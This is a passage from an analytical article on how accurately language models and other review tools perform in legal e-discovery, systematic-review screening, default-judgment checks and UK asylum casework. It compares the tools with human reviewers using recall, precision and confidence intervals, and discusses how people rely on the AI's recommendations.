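| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | about 1% | about 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The language model flagged 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents, including 64 of the 73 responsive ones. The managed review accepted 120, including 47 of the 73. The intervals for recall are wide because, with so few responsive documents, one more or less moves recall by 1.4 percentage points. The two intervals still do not overlap, and sampling chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The evidence of a difference in precision is weaker.

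The intervals don't account for mistakes by the expert himself, who later changed some of his answers after reading the tool's reasoning. According to Cameron, close calls were counted against the language model, so the scoring of those calls did not favour it. The managed review's own quality check had reported 100% recall, so anyone relying on that check would not have known about the missing third.

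In *Results Are In*, a summary for Relativity's blog, Keeling says the faster workflow also found more relevant documents. He acknowledges that its precision was lower, but argues that in many high-stakes matters the extra documents are worth the lower precision. His account fits the data as a comparison of two complete procedures, one using 18 hours of a lawyer's time and the other using 24 reviewers over seven business days.

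### Whether the two reviews did the same job

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data, which Redgrave gave them, and objected that the two reviews had different tasks. In the managed review, reviewers could reject documents the software had found, while the language model's results were not filtered. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both tools with and without this filtering.

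| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Relativity Active Learning |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The machine | 88% | 97.2% |

The original study compared the bottom left of this table with the top right. When the same people make the final decisions, the language model no longer does better than Active Learning. The 4.5-point difference in the top row is three or four documents in the sample, so it doesn't show that Active Learning is better either. Both figures are close to the highest possible with these reviewers, who rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted.

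The bottom row should be read more cautiously than Cormack and Grossman's summary suggests. Active Learning reaches 97.2% recall only if the team hands over all 34,409 documents it showed reviewers, which is 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have 76% recall. The precision of the Active Learning production would be about 9%, compared with 29% for the language model, which flagged only about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman write that producing documents this way would probably be disproportionate because of the cost of the review. They also accept that the language model does better than Active Learning at some points on the gain curve, but say the remaining differences are within the margin of error.

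The 97.2% is more useful for finding out where the managed review lost documents. It means that Active Learning put 71 of the 73 responsive documents in front of reviewers, who accepted 47. The managed review therefore missed 26, of which the software missed 2 and the reviewers rejected 24. That is still good reason for a law firm choosing between the two procedures to worry about the managed review as Redgrave ran it. But the gap in recall is little help in choosing between the two pieces of software, because nearly all of it arose when reviewers judged the documents. A different team of reviewers, or better instructions for the same team, might have closed much of the gap.

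The saving in hours depends on the same choice. Redgrave's 1,123 hours equal 31 to 40 documents an hour, depending on whether they include the later coding of the 10,595. The language model flagged about 10,000 documents in the whole collection. If people had to read those at the same pace before production, it would take another 250 to 330 hours and reduce the saving from 98% to about 70% or 75%. That would still save a lot of money, and it is closer to what a client would get if its lawyers were unwilling to hand over documents that nobody had read. Even a team that trusts the labels may need to read many of the flagged documents for privilege.

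#### Training on 2,000 decisions

Cormack and Grossman also ran their own software, S-CAL, on the documents. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions, excluding the expert's 1,000 documents, and repeated this 20 times with different samples. On average, S-CAL roughly matched the language model at both of the model's cut-offs. Converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and training and scoring then took 8 seconds on ordinary hardware. They add that S-CAL eventually reaches 100% recall and the language model never does, but this is a weak argument because any ranking reaches 100% if the team reviews every document on the list.

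Surprisingly, S-CAL agreed with the expert more than the reviewers who trained it did, with an overlap of 0.361 compared with 0.322. Cormack and Grossman report having seen this before. A likely reason is that the 24 reviewers made many mistakes that differed from one reviewer to the next, while a model trained on all their decisions mostly learns the patterns they have in common. It would not correct a misreading that the whole team shared.

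The result is good evidence that a team can avoid reading tens of thousands of documents without using a language model. It doesn't show that S-CAL takes less of people's time. At the managed review's pace, 2,000 decisions would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 for prompting, although an hour from a contract lawyer costs less than one from a senior lawyer. Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman its overage charges for the tool, so nobody can complete the cost comparison from the published data. Cormack and Grossman also ran S-CAL when the language model's results on the same data set were already known. In a fairer test, both sides would commit to a method before seeing any results.

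#### How far the reviewers and the expert disagreed

The reviewers rejected a third of the documents the expert judged responsive, but they accepted more documents overall. The published percentages imply that in the sample they accepted about 124 documents and the expert 73, with 48 in common. The expert therefore rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Reviewers worn down by searching for rare documents would be expected to accept too few, so these figures fit better with reviewers interpreting a difficult standard differently from the expert or less consistently.

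An overlap of 0.322 is also fairly normal. Cormack and Grossman list earlier pairs of professional reviewers with overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350. People agree with themselves more than with each other, but not perfectly. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that when a state archivist judged the same records at two different times, the overlap was between 0.602 and 0.806, depending on the question. The Redgrave team therefore looks like an ordinary team working on a hard task, and its 64% recall is probably not the result of unusually poor reviewers.

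The language model at its stricter cut-off matched the expert most closely, with an overlap of 0.421. At the looser cut-off, which produced the advertised 88% recall, the overlap was only 0.275 because the model let in so many irrelevant documents. The good result at the stricter cut-off may mean that the model applied the legal standard better than the reviewers did, or that the lawyer who wrote the prompt happened to read the standard the way the expert did. Outsiders can't check because Redgrave has kept its prompts and the method for developing them confidential. The question would be easier to settle if a second expert, with no connection to the prompt, labelled the same 1,000 documents.

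#### Interests and limits

Both sides have something to gain. *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, Relativity's page for the study, leads with a "98% Reduction in Review Hours". Relativity sells both tools in the trial, but the language model is the newer product. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant, but it sells reviews that use such technology and says the findings let practitioners adopt the technology confidently. Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL, the methods that perform best in their reanalysis. Their main objection doesn't depend on these methods, since anyone can see that only one of the reviews included a human veto.

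The dispute also rests on documents from one lawsuit, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing prompts. The opioid litigation was heavily publicized, so a language model's training data may have included much more about it than about an obscure contract dispute. The 45,004 documents were not randomly selected from the collection of 1.4 million, and the proportion of relevant documents in the full collection may be quite different.

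Richness, the share of documents that are relevant, matters for anyone hoping to repeat the result. The Redgrave paper notes that richness was 7.3%, well below the 20–25% the study was designed for, and suggests that precision would have been better in a richer collection. Cormack and Grossman reply that they find no evidence for this, but precision must rise with richness if the tool's error rates stay the same. The language model flagged 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents in the sample, or 17%. With that rate and 88% recall, precision would be about 56% at a richness of 20%.

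As Cormack and Grossman point out, the same arithmetic gives lower precision when responsive documents are rarer. If only 1% of the 1.4 million documents were responsive, precision would be about 5%, and the tool would flag about 240,000 irrelevant documents. But a low share of responsive documents doesn't fully explain the Redgrave precision. Responsive documents were much rarer in the 2009 email evaluation, yet precision was still above 67%, which is possible only if the systems flagged fewer than 1% of the irrelevant emails. The Redgrave standard was probably harder to apply, and the looser cut-off raised recall but lowered precision. A firm with a large collection should therefore measure the false alarm rate on its own documents before assuming that nobody will need to read what the tool flags.

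### A second study, and coding by issue

The same law firm partner also led a study of the tool on 1,600 documents from a real client's finished legal matter. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compares the tool's labels with those of human reviewers. The version published in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* (2026) gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Citations should use these figures rather than the 89% and 85% in an earlier preprint.

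Recall is close to the Redgrave result, but precision is three times as high, perhaps because the sample contained a larger share of responsive documents. At the Redgrave study's error rates, precision would be 84% in a collection where half of the documents were responsive, so the higher precision does not by itself show that the tool was more accurate. The reference standards also differed. In the Redgrave study, an expert who had not seen the tool's answers judged a random sample. Here, the tool was compared with human reviewers' coding, so a responsive document that the tool flagged but the reviewers had rejected would have counted as an error by the tool.

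Keeling and colleagues also tested issue coding, in which reviewers tag each document with the questions in the case that it bears on, such as who knew about a defect and when. Results were mixed, and accuracy often depended on how subtle the issue was. That makes sense, because a case may have ten issues, each with its own definition, and an email can be plainly responsive while its bearing on any one of them is debatable. Issue coding is also harder to test. The team in EDRM's *Case Study* decided that formally validating nine issues would take too long and did a lighter check instead, which was reasonable because it wanted the tags only to organise its reading. A team that used such tags to decide which documents a witness's lawyer never sees would need to measure recall for each issue separately, which would take a large sample for any issue that appears in only a few documents.

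## Screening medical studies for a systematic review

Teams screening studies for a systematic review are more cautious than lawyers because their omissions are harder to detect. In litigation, the other side may notice that relevant emails are missing and complain. A systematic review has no opposing party, and a reader who sees only the list of included studies can seldom tell that one is missing. Review teams therefore keep doubtful records and usually have two people make each decision.

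### From database search to treatment recommendation

The review team first writes eligibility criteria, which typically specify the patients, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the type of study. It searches several databases, removes duplicates and screens each title and abstract against the criteria. It then obtains the full article for every record it keeps and decides again whether to include it. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% of the articles found end up in the review.

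Two people usually screen the studies for a systematic review because one person alone misses too many. Aigner and colleagues cite research in which single reviewers missed up to 13% of relevant articles, and they use 86% recall as their benchmark for one person. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched that benchmark on average across six reviews, but its results varied greatly between reviews. A model can therefore match one screener and still miss too many studies for a careful review, which uses more than one screener.

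The damage from a missed study depends on which study it is. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools their results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Each study's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of random error. Suppose four small trials of a drug each find an improvement of 2.5 points on a symptom scale, with a standard error of 2, and one large trial finds no improvement, with a standard error of 1. Each small trial has a weight of 0.25, and the large one has 1. The pooled improvement is 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.6, so the drug may have no effect.

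If a screener wrongly rejects the large trial, the pooled improvement doubles to 2.5 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5. A guideline panel might well recommend the drug on that evidence. If the screener instead rejects one of the small trials, the pooled improvement changes only slightly, to 1.1 points, though recall is 80% in both cases.

### What the model may decide

A team can replace one of its two human screeners with the model, which saves about half of the screening time. It can keep both people and add the model as a third screener, which saves no time but may catch a study they missed. Or it can let the model exclude studies on its own, which saves the most time but means that nobody reads the studies it rejects.

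With more than one reader, the team also needs a rule for disagreements. If the team keeps every record that either reader keeps, recall is highest, but the team has the most full articles to read. If a senior colleague settles each disagreement, the team reads fewer articles, but she may reject a study that one reader had rightly kept. Under either rule, the team loses any study that both readers reject.

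The instructions to the model can also favour recall. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) told three models to reject an abstract only if it explicitly contradicted a criterion. If the abstract left something unclear, the model had to assume the full article might meet the criterion. The team refined the wording using five example studies for each of five reviews, aiming for 100% recall regardless of how much reading that left.

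Across the five reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 179 of 181 eligible studies at the abstract stage and Llama 3.1 kept 176, but Qwen 2.5 kept only 148. The same approach to instructions thus gave 99% recall with one model and 82% with another, so a team can't assume that a prompt will achieve the same recall with a different model. Lenient screening with Gemini would have left people 3% of the records to read in one review and 35% in another. Llama was sometimes too lenient. For example, it accepted a rodent study for a review of human patients because the results might be relevant to humans.

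The model had to keep a study if its abstract left a criterion unclear, but reject it if the full article did. In a review of statins, Gemini kept all 30 eligible studies at the abstract stage, but its recall on the full articles was between 83% and 90% over three runs. Looareesuwan and colleagues intended the models to support a second reviewer, who could still recover eligible studies that the model had rejected. A team that let the model exclude studies on its own would need lenient instructions at both stages.

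Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model here too. In one set of 9,695 software-engineering articles, Madeyski and colleagues found that the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, while the best model under a ten-to-one weighting missed 5.8%.

### Two human workflows against seven model runs

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models on the same 1,131 records. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before screening began. The review was a scoping review, which maps a field of research, and its subject was psychology, not medicine. It covered how people interpret each other's gaze, so screeners had to judge what a study was really about, which is harder than checking whether it is a randomised trial of a particular drug.

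The review lead screened every record, and four trained student assistants each screened a share of the same records. The researchers then ran three models through their ordinary web interfaces. They uploaded the records in files of about 100, all at once, or in files that the model worked through ten records at a time.

| Workflow | Records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
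| Four assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100 | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100, repeated | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4, given the records in files of 100, did about as well as either human workflow. It took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of people's time per run, compared with nearly 20 hours for the lead. Gemini 3.1 had the highest recall, but it found only three more eligible studies than the lead and kept 164 more records to read. Both models that received all the records at once missed a third of the eligible studies. The study wasn't designed to isolate the cause, but a team that plans to upload its whole search in one file should test that approach first.

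#### Why the recall is "operational"

Figalová and colleagues call their recall "operational" because they don't know how many eligible studies the 1,131 records contain. They sought the full article only when at least one of four workflows kept the record: the lead, the assistants, the first GPT-5.4 run or the Gemini 3 run, with both models working in files of 100. They therefore didn't seek articles for 209 records, and they couldn't obtain another 63 articles. The lead judged the remaining 859 and found 316 eligible.

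An eligible study that all four workflows rejected is not among the 316, so missing it does not lower recall. If there were ten such studies, recall for the first GPT-5.4 run would be 80.1%, not 82.6%. There may well be some, because a later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 records, and on a second look two of those deserved a full reading. The method also puts later runs, including Gemini 3.1, at a disadvantage, because finding a study that the four missed does not raise their recall. Because the lead alone decided which articles were eligible, the reference standard may favour her reading of the criteria.

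#### Pairs of readers, and the same model twice

Figalová and colleagues also calculated what pairs of readers would have found if the team kept every record that either reader kept.

| Pair | Records kept | Eligible studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and assistants | 647 | 310 (98.1%) |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 307 (97.2%) |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 296 (93.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 548 | 276 (87.3%) |

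Each reader alone missed about 17% to 18% of the eligible studies. If their misses had been unrelated, every pair would have found about 97%. The lead's misses overlapped little with those of GPT-5.4, so the model made a good second reader for her. The assistants' misses overlapped more with the model's. A second run of GPT-5.4 helped least, because it mostly repeated the first run's mistakes. All these figures somewhat overstate how many eligible studies were found, since they leave out any study that all four original workflows missed.

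The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same prompt and files and had almost identical recall, but they disagreed on 94 records. Of those, 29 were eligible studies, 14 kept only by the first run and 15 only by the second. The lead and the assistants disagreed more often, on 27% of the records, and 98 eligible studies were kept by only one of them. The model's inconsistency is therefore no reason to prefer a single human screener, but the team should save the model's output because a later run may not reproduce it.

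### One set of decisions, two recall figures

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o as the only screener deciding which records to exclude. They used a living systematic review, which its team updates as new research appears. The review covered drugs that act on dopamine for people with depression who have lost interest or pleasure in things. People had already screened all the records, so the researchers could simulate how much work the model would have saved and which relevant studies it would have missed.

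| | Reading saved | Kept, of records people passed at abstract stage | Kept, of studies finally included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 66% | 265 of 290 (91%) | 60 of 60 |
| First update | 79% | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 |
| Second update | 86% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 2 of 2 |

In the second update, the model's recall was 58% against people's abstract-stage decisions and 100% against the studies finally included. The difference comes from five records that people passed at the abstract stage but rejected after reading the full article, so rejecting them earlier did no harm to the review. The studies finally included are the better standard for judging whether the model would have damaged the result. The 58% mainly shows that the model was less cautious than the people were.

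But the studies included in the final review form a much smaller test set, and all of them had already passed human screening. The scoring would therefore have counted it as an error if the model kept an eligible study that people had wrongly rejected, as in the legal study of 1,600 documents.

The model was more consistent in a test by Homiar and colleagues than in the gaze review. They ran 73 included studies through GPT-4o ten times each, and it made one wrong exclusion in 730 decisions. They had set the model to minimise randomness and used more concrete criteria, and either could explain the difference. GPT-4o performed worst on very short abstracts, so its errors may cluster in those records, which Homiar and colleagues suggest passing to a person.

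The savings don't include the estimated 30 to 40 hours that the researchers spent writing and testing prompts. The model would have saved 14 to 35 hours over the two updates, based on the two to five minutes per record that Homiar and colleagues take from earlier research. That might not offset the preparation time, although the savings on the original search, with 11,939 records, would have exceeded it many times over. Savings also have to be weighed against the loss of relevant studies, which none of the five papers claiming workload savings that Madeyski and colleagues examined had quantified.

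### Why a perfect score on 20 studies proves little

Suppose a review has 20 eligible studies. A model that misses one has 95% recall, and no score between 95% and 100% is possible. If it finds all 20, it has 100% recall in that review, but the team wants to know how it will do in the next one.

The 95% confidence interval for recall when a model finds 20 out of 20 eligible studies is 83% to 100%. At a true recall of 83%, the model would find all 20 only 2.5% of the time (0.83 to the power of 20). A model that misses one study in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. To raise the lower limit to 95%, a model would have to find 72 out of 72. By the same method, the interval is 94% to 100% for the 60 out of 60 in the dopamine review, and 16% to 100% for the 2 out of 2 in its second update, which is close to no evidence.

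These intervals also assume that the next review will be about as difficult. The results of Aigner and colleagues suggest otherwise, so 72 studies from several reviews would be better evidence than 72 from one.

In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the full articles for three orthopaedic reviews. Two people also screened the articles, and a senior author settled every disagreement. GPT-5 found 9 of 9 eligible studies in one review and 14 of 15 in each of the other two. The confidence interval is 66% to 100% for the perfect score and 68% to 99.8% for each of the others, so the study can't show which topic suited the model best. In one of the two misses, the text-extraction program had apparently failed to capture the relevant details, an error that better instructions would not have fixed.

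GPT-5's decision matched the senior author's final decision in all seven cases where the two human readers had disagreed, so it shows promise as a third reader. But nobody checked the decisions on which all three readers agreed. GPT-5 had also selected the articles from their abstracts, so the test excluded any study it had rejected at that stage. Vivekanantha and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that with 15 eligible studies, missing even one can make a meta-analysis misleading.

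### A review with poor recall

Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) had two models screen the 1,888 records for their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or either model's reported confidence was below 80%. To test the models, people labelled a random sample of 150 records and found 80 relevant. Llama 3.3 had found 54 of those, a recall of 67.5% (interval 57% to 77%), and Llama 4 Scout had found 64, a recall of 80% (interval 70% to 87%).

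Together, the models did at least as well as the better one alone, because a record went to a person if either model flagged it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 80 both models missed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 16. That number matters more than either model's recall, because a study that both models confidently rejected had no obvious way back into the review.

It is more worrying that only 390 records went forward to full-text review. If 53% of a random sample was relevant, the full set should have contained about 1,000 relevant records. Chance variation in the sample can't explain a gap that large. The people who labelled the sample may have applied a looser standard than the one used in the review, the sample may not have been truly random, or the process may have lost more than half of the relevant records. The published account doesn't give enough detail to tell which.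 Readers can make the same comparison for any review that reports a random sample.

### Human oversight and the model's label

Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health care, published a joint position on AI on 11 November 2025 with three similar organisations, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) says that teams should use AI with human oversight and fully report any use that makes or suggests judgements. It holds the people conducting the review responsible for the decision to use AI. They must also show that AI won't compromise the review, according to *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the library of NYMC, a medical college.

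A person who independently reads every record alongside the model clearly provides oversight. A team that lets the model exclude records alone and then checks a sample of those exclusions may not, and a small sample would be weak evidence that the review was safe.

Oversight may also weaken if the screener sees the model's answer first, but none of these studies measured how seeing it changes a screener's decisions. In the gaze review, people finished screening before the models began, and Homiar and colleagues compared GPT-4o with decisions that people had already made. In the overcrowding review, people did work from the models' output, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare those people's decisions with ones made without it.

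The 97.2% recall for the lead and GPT-5.4 therefore applies when the lead reads each abstract without knowing the model's label. If she saw the label and always followed it, the pair's recall would be 82.6%, the same as GPT-5.4 alone. A team can avoid that risk by hiding the label until she has recorded her own decision.

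## Checking court and government case files

A trial with debt-collection cases from Los Angeles measured how people decide when they can see a model's answer, which the screening studies did not. Checking court files differs from sorting emails or abstracts because each file is used to decide one person's case, and the reviewer checks it against a list of legal requirements. If the reviewer misses a defect, the court may order someone to pay a debt that nobody has properly proved. Asylum caseworkers in Britain also use AI on case files, and a mistake can send someone back into danger.

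### Four minutes per file

If the defendant in a lawsuit never responds, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The plaintiff is often a debt buyer, a company that bought the unpaid debt. California law requires debt buyers to prove, for example, that they own the debt and that they sued in time. With no defendant to object, court staff are usually the only people who could notice that the papers don't meet the law's requirements.

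The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the staff spend an average of four minutes on each. A file has about 55 pages, so they spend just over four seconds on each page.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt past the four-year limit for suing. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount because the plaintiff had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, and 32% had errors the plaintiff should have had to correct first. If 4% of 30,000 judgments a year are wrong, that is 1,200, although the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The court had rejected none of the requests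 in a random sample of 92, though six had major defects.

Law students working as research assistants set the reference standard, spending an average of 14 minutes on a file. Three of them checked each file independently, and the majority decided. They agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement, but people often agree by chance when most files satisfy most requirements. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when people agree perfectly. It was between 0.50 and 0.77 for the five requirements where the researchers could calculate it, so some of the "errors" in the trial are probably debatable.

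### Quotations first, then a recommendation

The researchers designed their tool, the Default Assistant, with the court's judges and attorneys. It converts the scanned pages to text and, for each item on the checklist, searches for the four or ten pages most likely to matter. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts relevant quotations and tables from those pages. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original file, discards any it can't find and replaces the rest with the exact wording. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes an explanation, in which each citation links to its source page.

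With this order of steps, the assistant can't support a recommendation with a quotation that isn't in the file. It can still misread a real quotation, or miss the decisive one if the search doesn't retrieve the right page. Worledge and colleagues report that such search failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

### The trial with law students

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to review files with or without the assistant, using the same checklist. Each student had 12 cases and at most ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied. The results cover 204 reviews in each group, but 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews in total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

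Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%). Their error rate fell from about 12% to about 6%. They also took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

The table separates the errors into missed defects and false alarms, in which a reviewer rejected something that was in order. The counts are calculated from the percentages Worledge and colleagues published. A file counts more than once if several people in the same group reviewed it.

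| Requirement | Defects | Missed, unaided → aided | False alarms, unaided → aided | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 18% |
| Amount matches the complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 | 24% |
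| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | none | 10 → 4 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | none | 7 → 3 | 30% |
| Total | 89 | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 | 25.9% |

Errors clearly fell on the first three requirements, by 47% to 62%. To check these, a reviewer has to search many pages of evidence for one fact, but she can confirm it in seconds once she finds the right page. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, because she has to piece together a series of sales. The improvement there could be due to chance, as could the improvement on proof of agreement, where reviewers already knew where to look and got 95% right without help.

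Of the 76 errors that the aided group avoided, 68 were false alarms. Fewer false alarms help plaintiffs with valid claims and save the court from sending papers back needlessly, but they do less for defendants, who depend on the reviewer to catch defects. Recall of defects rose from 75% to 84%, and six of the eight extra defects caught were excessive claims. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 excessive claims, while those without it caught 11. False alarms on that requirement rose by five, so accuracy hardly changed and the assistant appears to have helped least there. Even so, catching more excessive claims might be its main benefit to defendants facing inflated judgments. The evidence is thin because Worledge and colleagues attribute the difference to only one or two cases.

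As with the litigation team's emails, accuracy is a poor measure of what reviewers miss. Only 89 of each group's 1,428 decisions concerned a defect, so someone who approved every file unread would have made two fewer errors than the aided group.

### Accepting the assistant's mistakes

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly in the same files. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but it occurred across the checklist even though every recommendation came with citations. The students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from these errors. The aided and unaided students were different people, so the comparison can't prove that any particular student would have answered correctly alone.

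The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and students using it about 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' checking may therefore have added little to overall accuracy. Following the assistant's mistakes doesn't fully explain this. The assistant made roughly 100 mistakes, and if students caught more than half of them, then about 40 or more of the students' own 91 errors came from overruling correct advice. If a court only warned its staff not to trust the assistant, they could overrule correct advice more often.

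Worledge and colleagues also replaced the defendants' names with names associated with different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This result is reassuring about how the assistant handles names, but the experiment didn't test the people who act on its recommendations.

### Whether the court would gain as much

The trial can't show whether the assistant helps with the most serious defects. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students working alone caught the defect in eight of those reviews, and students with the assistant caught it in nine.

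Even the unaided students did much better than the court, which had missed all six such defects in its sample of 92. The students had an explicit checklist and took nearly six minutes per file, at 49 seconds for each of seven requirements. A checklist and two more minutes might therefore prevent many bad judgments without any AI. The trial can't separate the effects of the checklist and the extra time because nobody in it worked as the court's staff do now, with four minutes and no standard checklist.

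The 25.9% also doesn't mean that the court would save a quarter of its time, because students with the assistant still took over four minutes per file, about the court's present pace. Experienced staff would probably be faster, but they would also make fewer errors for the assistant to prevent. With only four minutes per file, they might also check its citations less carefully. Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because the unaided students had more time than court staff. That seems right about the unaided group, but the test doesn't show what hurried staff would do with the recommendations.

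Recording unfinished items as satisfied could also have distorted the results. Most requirements were satisfied, so a student who ran out of time usually got credit for answers she hadn't given. But if an unfinished item was defective, the website recorded a miss. If the unaided students ran out of time more often, the trial overstated their accuracy and understated their recall. The paper doesn't report how often students ran out of time.

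The students used the assistant for a few hours, in a test run by the people who built it. A clerk who has seen it be right many times may stop opening the citations. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should provide much better evidence of whether this happens.

### Pointing to the text or summarising it

An earlier experiment compared two kinds of help that the Los Angeles trial couldn't separate. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find particular text in legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and judge the complaints' quality. Each student got a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the complaint, both, or neither.

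Highlighting cut the time by 30% without lowering any measure of quality. The summary changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and the experiment used a commercial model.

A likely explanation is that highlighting shortens the search and keeps readers in the document, where they can judge the passage for themselves. A summary gives them more to read, and they still have to find the passage. This fits the Los Angeles results, where people gained most when the assistant took them to a fact buried in a long file. But a one-sentence summary is a weak test of summaries in general, because it could hardly have helped anyone find a particular passage. A two-page digest of a long file might do better.

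What the software highlights also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe earlier research in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, the time per document fell from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

Much of the earlier research on machine advice in courts concerned risk scores, which rate a defendant's risk as a number or category. Nielsen and colleagues found small or mixed effects in those studies. In Virginia, for example, judges departed from the scores in favour of young defendants and against Black defendants, and the overall imprisonment rate did not fall. One possible reason for the weak results is that a score gives a judge little information and no passage to look up and check.

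The Los Angeles assistant gave both a conclusion and the evidence for it. No group in that trial saw recommendations without citations, so the result doesn't show how much the citations contributed. The British government has tried summaries without citations.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

People who seek asylum in Britain explain in an interview why they fear returning home, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. A caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, then decides whether they qualify for protection. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers questions about the government's guidance on conditions in each country.

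The Home Office piloted both tools between May and December 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Those with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country information. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the ministry chose the offices based on availability.

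Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This limits the pilot's value as evidence of safety, because it couldn't test what caseworkers do with a faulty summary.

The designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time because the references were missing. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers replied to the survey the ministry used. Of those, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% (about eleven) thought they contained the right amount of information.

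#### Whether anyone measured decision quality

The Home Office checked the quality of decisions only loosely. Assessors used Calibre, the ministry's quality-assurance system, to review a sample of decisions from each group, and upheld a similar share in both. The ministry concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decisions. It didn't publish the sample size.

A sample from this pilot would probably have been too small to detect serious harm. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that assessors rated 7% of decisions as probably wrong or seriously flawed in the year to March 2025. The ministry would have needed to check about 300 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing if summaries doubled that rate, but the pilot logged only 95 cases in the whole comparison group.

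Tuckett, the independent inspector of the immigration system, also found problems with the measure. His inspectors calculated from Calibre that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, but the ministry's figure was 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two. Senior staff who checked the assessors' work on decisions found only 38% of it satisfactory. In another exercise, 37 of 47 sampled decisions to grant asylum lacked enough evidence to support them. Nobody has linked these failures to AI, but they make the quality of existing decisions a low standard for AI-assisted decisions to match.

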